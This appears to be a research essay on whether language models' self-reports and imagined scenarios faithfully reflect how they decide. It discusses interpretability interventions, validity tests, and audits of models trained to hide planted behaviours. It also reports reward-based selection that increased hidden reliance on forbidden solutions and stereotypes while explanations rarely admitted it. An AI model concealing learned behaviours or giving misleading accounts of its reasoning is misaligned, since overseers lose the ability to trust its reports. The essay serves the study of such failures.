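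When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider", a word that appears in neither the sentence nor the answer. The researchers swapped the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", and the answer changed from 8 to 6. In 50 questions that also required an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the predicted answer 70 per cent of the time, so in those cases the lens had found something the model used to answer.

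Only a small part of the activations can affect what the model says in this way. Gurnee and colleagues split the activation pattern for a concept into a "word part", made up of a few of the lens's word patterns, and a remainder. The word part accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the pattern's variance. They then asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. Replacing the word part with that of another item of the same kind put the new item among the model's five most likely answers 59 per cent of the time. Changing the remainder by the same amount did so 5 per cent of the time. Some difference is expected because the lens is designed to find activations that lead to words, but the remainder is strikingly large.

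The lens also helps explain the guessing in Lederman and Mahowald's experiment. When the researchers supplied the claim that Sonnet 4.5 had detected a thought and let the model name it, its most likely guess without any injection was "elephant". The lens already showed "elephant" while the model was reading the question, so it was a real internal state even though nobody had injected it. When the researchers injected "lightning" only into the user's message, the model usually named lightning at the right point in its reply and did not mention it earlier. So a concept injected before the response can determine what the model reports, which Lederman and Mahowald's results had left in doubt. This doesn't show that the model noticed the concept, because the researchers had written the claim of detection.

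The most important experiment for the question of a common source gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and exchanged the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while the model read the question:

| Task | Normal response | After the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
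| Say whether the passage switches language, when it contains a French sentence | Yes | Yes |

The lens showed the word "Spanish" in all four tasks, but the model used that pattern only to name the language or reason about it. It used something else to write Spanish and to notice the French sentence. The results were similar across eight passages.

Another experiment used text with lines of a fixed width. When the model continued the text, it broke the lines in about the right place, but the lens showed no numbers. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared, and swapping those in the forties for those in the sixties changed the model's answer from 46 to 65. The same swap did not affect where the model broke the lines. The question had put the length into a form the model could report, but the line breaks still depended on another form.

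A model that has to judge the case of the baby on the floor in one word might work out that the parent is caring and reason from that to "not wrong", as it reasons from the spider to its legs. A description of the motive could then share a source with the verdict. Or the model might reach the verdict as automatically as it continues a Spanish passage, and form a description of the motive only when asked. Finding "caring" with the lens during the verdict would not show which of these happened, since "Spanish" was visible in tasks where the model did not use it. Gurnee and colleagues warn that one can't always guess which tasks are automatic. Their lens also covers only concepts that the model writes as a single word or piece of a word.

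They then trained a model on what it would say if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. The training taught it to state ethical principles when interrupted. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted, although it had not been trained on that behaviour. In those uninterrupted situations, the lens now showed words such as "ethical" and "honest", and removing the patterns for these words from the activations undid most of the improvement.

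Guo and colleagues had found that a model's reports changed after its behaviour did, and this study found that the effect also runs in the other direction. Together, the two results are the best evidence so far that a report and a decision can share a source, at least after suitable training. They are weaker evidence that the details of a report come from that source. A model whose activations represent "honest" may behave more honestly and mention honesty if interrupted, but take the rest of its report from general knowledge.

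## Tests an imagined scenario should pass before it is trusted

A researcher who wants to rely on a scenario must find out how much of it reflects the model's decision, and she can't do that from a single observation. Psychologists have the same difficulty when they measure anxiety or intelligence.

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, explained how to validate an indirect measure. They imagined a test whose scores have a correlation of 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. If it measures anxiety, the scores should also correlate with friends' ratings of how tense a student is and with how badly the student thinks after painful electric shocks. They should correlate only weakly with career plans, which should be more closely related to ambition.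 Each prediction could fail. The test has more construct validity when more of the predictions come true and when they rule out more rival explanations.

Cronbach and Meehl add that a researcher can't maintain her claim if the predictions keep failing, and that she should say how valid the measure is instead of just calling it valid. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown because few people do this work.

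The claim to test is that the content of a stated scenario reflects what the model uses to decide. Seven predictions follow from it, and each, if it holds, counts against a different rival explanation. The predictions that take the least effort to test come first.

| Prediction | Rival explanation it counts against |
|---|---|
| The scenario stays much the same when the researcher repeats or rewords the request | Its content is an accident of sampling or wording |
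| It helps an observer predict the model's decisions on new cases | It has nothing to do with the decisions |
| It helps more than a scenario written by a similar model | It contains only what any such model knows |
| It changes with details that affect the decision, and not with others | It is a stock story for this kind of situation |
| Probes find its content in the activations behind the decision | The model worked the content out only when asked |
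| Changing that content in the activations changes both scenario and decision as predicted | The content is present but unused, or the two outputs have separate sources |
| The method succeeds on models that researchers trained to follow a known rule | The method works only where common sense supplies the right reason |

### Repeating the request

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) collects examples of how fragile psychological measures of language models can be. In one, GPT-4's accuracy on a variant of a false-belief test fell from 97.5 per cent to zero when an object in the story was on a box instead of in it. In another, models changed their moral judgments when the label "Case 1" became "(A)".

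A researcher studying the scenario of the baby on the floor might therefore ask about the narrator's motive in five wordings, ten times each. She should compare the answers by meaning, since "wants the baby to sleep" and "is settling a newborn" describe the same motive. If the narrator is caring in half the answers and careless in the rest, she can't learn much from any single answer.

If a model imagines the same scenario on every run, that alone is weak evidence that the scenario reflects how it decides, because a stock story would also stay the same. When the model's verdict varies between runs, this stability can count against the scenario, because a description that never changes can't explain the variation.

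### An invented example of prediction

Suppose a researcher has 500 new situations and wants to know whether a model's scenarios reveal how it will judge them. In one run, the model writes a scenario for each situation. In a separate run, it answers "wrong" or "not wrong" without seeing the scenario. An observer, which could be a person or another language model, then predicts the answers. The researcher removes any sentence that states a verdict. These results are invented:

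| What the observer sees | Correct predictions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The situation alone | 350 of 500 | 70% |
| The situation and a similar model's scenario | 400 of 500 | 80% |
| The situation and the model's own scenario | 410 of 500 | 82% |

The model's own scenarios add 12 points. But scenarios from a model with no access to the decisions add 10, so only 2 of the 12 points are specific to the model.

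The researcher can claim that the scenarios help predict this model's answers, and that most of the help comes from content a similar model would also supply. The 10 points that come from this shared content are not evidence of privileged access. The scenarios may still be right about the decision, since two similar models may well judge babies on floors for the same reason.

Even the remaining 2 points could be due to chance. Suppose the observer was right only with the model's own scenario in 30 cases, and only with the other model's in 20. If neither set of scenarios were better, a split at least this uneven would still occur about one time in five, so she needs more cases before she can claim any advantage.

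If the advantage remains, it may still come from tone. A model that is about to condemn an act might describe it in slightly harsher words, which would help the observer even if the motives and consequences in the scenario didn't affect the verdict. The researcher could have a third model rewrite all the scenarios in the same flat style and check whether the advantage persists. An average can also hide a useful pattern. The 2 points might come entirely from 40 unusual situations in which the model's own scenarios are far better than the other model's, and those may be the cases she cares about most.

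Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, makes a similar argument about research that uses language models to explain people's decisions. A system could predict a person's choice from surface patterns and then add a persuasive reason. Wang asks researchers to show that their evidence would differ for such a system, and to claim no more than the evidence supports. In the invented example, the similar model serves as the weaker system, and it nearly matches the original.

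### Changing one detail

An observer may succeed because the scenarios capture broad differences between situations, such as whether anyone gets hurt. Changing a single detail is a more precise test. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Jordan stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report. Asked whether Jordan wants to be helpful or to take credit, a model chooses "to be helpful". When the researcher adds the word "secretly" before "stays late", the model switches to "to take credit". The added word caused the switch, so a faithful explanation should mention the secrecy. If the word had not changed the answer, the explanation should have left it out.

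Cheah and colleagues score a model by a correlation over many such cases:

score = correlation(influence, mention)

Influence is 1 if the added detail changed the answer and 0 if it didn't, and mention is 1 if the explanation refers to the detail and 0 if it doesn't. A model scores zero if it mentions every detail or none of them. If half the details matter, a model that mentions three quarters of those and leaves out three quarters of the rest scores 0.5. The two models tested, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, scored close to zero before special training.

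The same test would work for scenarios. A researcher could put the baby on the floor of a building site, or have the narrator lay it down on a Tuesday. She would have to check the model's verdicts to see which detail matters, because the same detail may affect some models and not others. The scoring is also rather crude, because a word can strengthen the answer a model was already going to give, and a correct explanation that mentioned the word would count as a mistake.

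### Checking the activations

A scenario could pass all these tests and still be a well-informed guess, so the researcher also examines the run in which the model gave its verdict. She trains a probe for one part of the scenario, such as a caring motive, on other situations described in many ways. She then checks whether the probe's output on the verdict run matches the motive in the scenario, and does so better than a text-only classifier. The scenario must not be in the context during that run, or the probe could detect the scenario itself.

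If they agree, she can use what the probe found to design an intervention. Changing a caring motive to a hostile one in the verdict run should change the verdict. The corresponding change in the scenario run should make the model describe a hostile narrator. Both results could also occur if she had only made the model disapprove of the scene, so she needs more specific predictions. The sentence about motive should change, but the sentence about who is present should not. The verdict should change where motive matters, as with the baby on the floor, but not where the act is wrong whatever the motive, as when someone leaves a baby in a hot car. An equally large change to something irrelevant, such as the colour of the blanket, should affect neither the verdict nor the motive the model describes.

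Some claims need less evidence than this. Lin requires interventions on the network only when researchers treat a language model as a model of human thought, and accepts behavioural evidence for claims about a model's stable patterns of behaviour. By the same reasoning, the first few tests are enough to support the claim that a model tends to describe parents as careless, but further tests are needed to show that it condemns parents because it pictures them as careless.

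### Models that follow a known rule

Researchers use the tests so far to discover how a model decides. They can also train a model to decide by a rule they have chosen and check whether a method recovers it. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each of 100 fictitious people. Macbeth, for example, was shopping for a condo and had randomly chosen preferences about features such as size and ceiling height. Atkinson and colleagues later used this approach for Gregor Samsa and his washing machines.

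The trained models' reported weights correlated with the weights behind their choices at 0.54 and 0.50. The original models' answers were almost unrelated to those weights (0.10 and −0.01), so common sense about condos can't explain the trained models' success.

Further results from Atkinson and colleagues show that agreement between a model's reports and its choices can mislead when nobody knows the rule behind the choices. Before the Qwen3 models were trained on any preferences, all but the smallest reported their own preferences better than chance, and larger models did better. The researchers suspect that common sense guided both the choices and the reports. After training on random preferences, models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters all learned to choose well, but only the largest began to regain its earlier accuracy in reporting. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters tended to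 report the reverse of their preferences, which the researchers can't explain. If these models had been tested only on their ordinary preferences, their reports would have seemed much more reliable.

A planted rule can be easier to find than a natural one. According to *Believe It or Not* (2025), asking a model whether it had any surprising beliefs often exposed a belief that researchers had planted, because of quirks in the training documents they had used. A method might therefore pass a test on planted rules by detecting traces of these quirks, then fail on a rule the model had learned in the usual way. In the experiments with Macbeth and Gregor Samsa, researchers also asked for numbers rather than scenarios. To test scenarios, researchers could train a model on verdicts that depend on randomly chosen features, such as whether anyone is watching, and see whether it starts to focus on onlookers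 when it describes new situations.

### Stories as a psychological test

The idea of construct validity came from a committee working out how to judge projective tests. In these tests, a person makes up a story about an ambiguous picture or describes an inkblot, and a psychologist looks for signs of personality or distress. *GenPT* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) adapts them for language models that play a character. It uses newly made pictures because models may have learned the classic ones and their standard interpretations. When shown one of the originals, Google's Gemini gave a card number and listed common readings of the picture.

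In GenPT, a model reads a character's profile, then tells stories about eight pictures, describes ten inkblots and completes twenty sentences. A second model scores these responses by rules adapted from clinical practice and turns the scores into a diagnosis. Wang and colleagues tested the method on 15 anime characters with known personality labels and 15 profiles labeled for depression and suicide risk, and compared it with standard questionnaires.

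Wang and colleagues checked whether the results changed when the model was told that it was in a job interview or a confidential counselling session. On the suicide questionnaire, 71 per cent of the changes in the interview and 88 per cent in the counselling session were towards lower risk, as if the character were hiding distress. GenPT showed no consistent shift, which they count as an advantage, but random scores wouldn't show one either. Agreement between the original and reframed results, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was between 0.67 and 0.79 for the suicide questionnaire and between −0.42 and 0.05 for GenPT. They attribute the low figures to the small number of profiles. They may be right, but in that case the experiment can't show that GenPT is stable.

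The comparison with the profiles' labels is just as uncertain. Depending on which of three models did the scoring, GenPT got the level of depression right for 3, 6 or 6 of the 15 profiles, compared with 2 for the questionnaire. It got the level of suicide risk right for 6, 4 or 1, compared with 3. There were four levels, so random guesses would be right about four times. The questionnaires did better than GenPT on personality.

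In another test, the model told its stories after reading a long, supportive counselling conversation, which should lower the character's depression. With Qwen3-8B as the scorer, the average level changed by 0.80 on the four-level scale, ten times as much as on the questionnaire. With one of the other two scorers it changed by 0.07, and with the other it didn't change. All three scored the same stories, so the result depended heavily on the scorer. Human projective tests have a similar weakness, and Cronbach and Meehl mention differences between examiners as a limit on the tests' validity.

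GenPT covers part of one of the seven tests, the one about changing details, because the interview and the counselling conversation are rough versions of an irrelevant and a relevant detail. Its labels describe profiles that the model had just read. A correct diagnosis would show that the profile shaped the stories, but another model with the same profile might tell equally revealing stories. Wang and colleagues did not make that comparison, test whether the stories predict the model's later decisions in character, or look for the character's distress in the model's activations.

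### Whether the scenario is still needed

Imagined scenarios are useful even if researchers have to examine the activations to test them. A scenario can suggest something nobody would have thought to probe for. Scenarios can also save work, because a researcher can check a sample thoroughly, learn how often they are right, and then use further scenarios without looking inside the model. Psychologists did something like this with the first intelligence tests. They valued Binet's scale at first because children's scores tended to agree with their teachers' judgments, and later relied on the scores even when teachers disagreed.

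Calibration of this kind works only if the new cases resemble the old ones. Suppose a researcher checks 300 scenarios and finds that the motive named in 270 of them, or 90 per cent, actually affected the verdict. The scenarios were right in 265 of the 280 ordinary situations but in only 5 of the 20 unusual ones. If half of next month's situations are unusual, she should expect about 60 per cent of the scenarios to be right instead of 90. People are most likely to want an explanation when a verdict is odd, so the cases they ask about will probably be harder than the sample.

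Some evidence suggests that accuracy carries over to new topics. Plunkett and colleagues trained their models further on examples of correct reports, then tested them on fictitious people whose weights had not appeared in those examples. The correlations rose from 0.54 to 0.74 for GPT-4o and from 0.50 to 0.75 for GPT-4o-mini. For preferences that nobody had planted, they rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. All these tests involved weighing five features of two options, and Plunkett and colleagues did not test whether the improvement extends to other kinds of decision.

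Cheah and colleagues did vary the kind of influence. They rewarded their two models whenever an explanation mentioned an added detail that had changed the answer or left out one that hadn't. For random words such as "secretly", the scores rose to 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen. The training also carried over to new sets of questions, with a best score of 0.69. (The paper reports this same score for two different training methods, and does the same with other scores for hints about what the user believes, so some of them may be errors.) The training carried over much less to new kinds of detail. Llama, trained only on random words, scored 0.18 on hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". Training on hints did not help with random words, and Qwen showed no transfer in either direction.

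So a model trained to report one kind of influence may still fail to report another. Cheah and colleagues also recorded which details affected the models' decisions before training but did not measure how much training changed those decisions, so they can't tell how much of the gain came from better explanations.

### New models

Transfer to a different model is even riskier. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) tested adapters that make a model report behaviours it has learned. Researchers train such an adapter on a collection of models with planted behaviours, then attach it to a model outside the collection. The adapters beat every other method on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have concerning planted behaviours and were trained not to admit them.

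*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) tried the same adapters on seven other hidden behaviours. Their success ranged from nearly perfect to zero, depending on the behaviour and how the model had learned it. Where the adapters found nothing, the models almost always (more than 95 per cent of the time) reported behaviours they didn't have. This is a particularly bad way for a calibrated method to fail, because someone who knew only the AuditBench result would have no reason to doubt the false reports.

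The paper proposes training a new adapter for each model from the data used to train that model. This avoids the need for transfer, but it gives up much of the saving expected from calibration, and outsiders rarely have the data. Some models may also be poorly suited to any method based on self-reports. *Did you lie?* (2026) found that Llama 3.3 70B reported unreliably on itself, both in its ordinary form and after researchers trained it to pursue a known hidden objective.

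### Training that rewards plausible explanations

Even for one model and one topic, a calibration can go out of date when developers retrain the model. Cronbach and Meehl discuss a similar problem with coaching, which makes a test less valid for a pupil if it improves her scores without also improving her schoolwork. Training could likewise make a model's scenarios more convincing without making them match its decisions any better.

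Developers often train language models using a reward model, a second network that scores responses roughly as a person would. The reward model receives the text of an explanation but not the computation behind the answer. In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B in a setting where it had an incentive to hide something. They gave it maths problems along with a book of solved problems that included the solution, and told it not to use the solutions. They generated up to 16 responses to each problem and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Accuracy rose from 75.2 per cent with one response to 93.6 per cent with 16, while the share of explanations that mentioned using the book fell from 2.7 to 1.7 per cent.

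Most of the improvement seems to come from choosing better answers rather than from more copying. Accuracy also rose when the book didn't contain the solution, and the advantage of having the solution there shrank from 18.8 to 15.0 points. But the book clearly helped, and hardly any explanations mentioned it.

A second experiment gives clearer evidence. Llama had to fill a gap in a sentence with a male or female pronoun, without relying on stereotypes about occupations. Selecting responses by their reward raised the share of stereotyped answers from 56.7 to 72.4 per cent. Naming the occupation instead of saying "person" accounted for 7.6 points of that share before selection and 20.9 points after. Admissions that the occupation had played a role rose only from 23.3 to 30.3 per cent. Selection therefore increased the stereotype's influence more than it increased the model's acknowledgement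 of it. Training the model on the reward model's preferences had a similar effect in seven of eight comparisons across the two tasks.

A researcher who had calibrated the explanations before such training would have trusted them too much afterwards, so she would need to repeat at least part of the calibration after each round. Developers can also change what they reward. Ferreira and colleagues gave the reward model information about whether the answer changed when they removed the solution or the occupation, and misleading explanations became less common in both tasks. They had to know in advance which influence the explanations might leave out.
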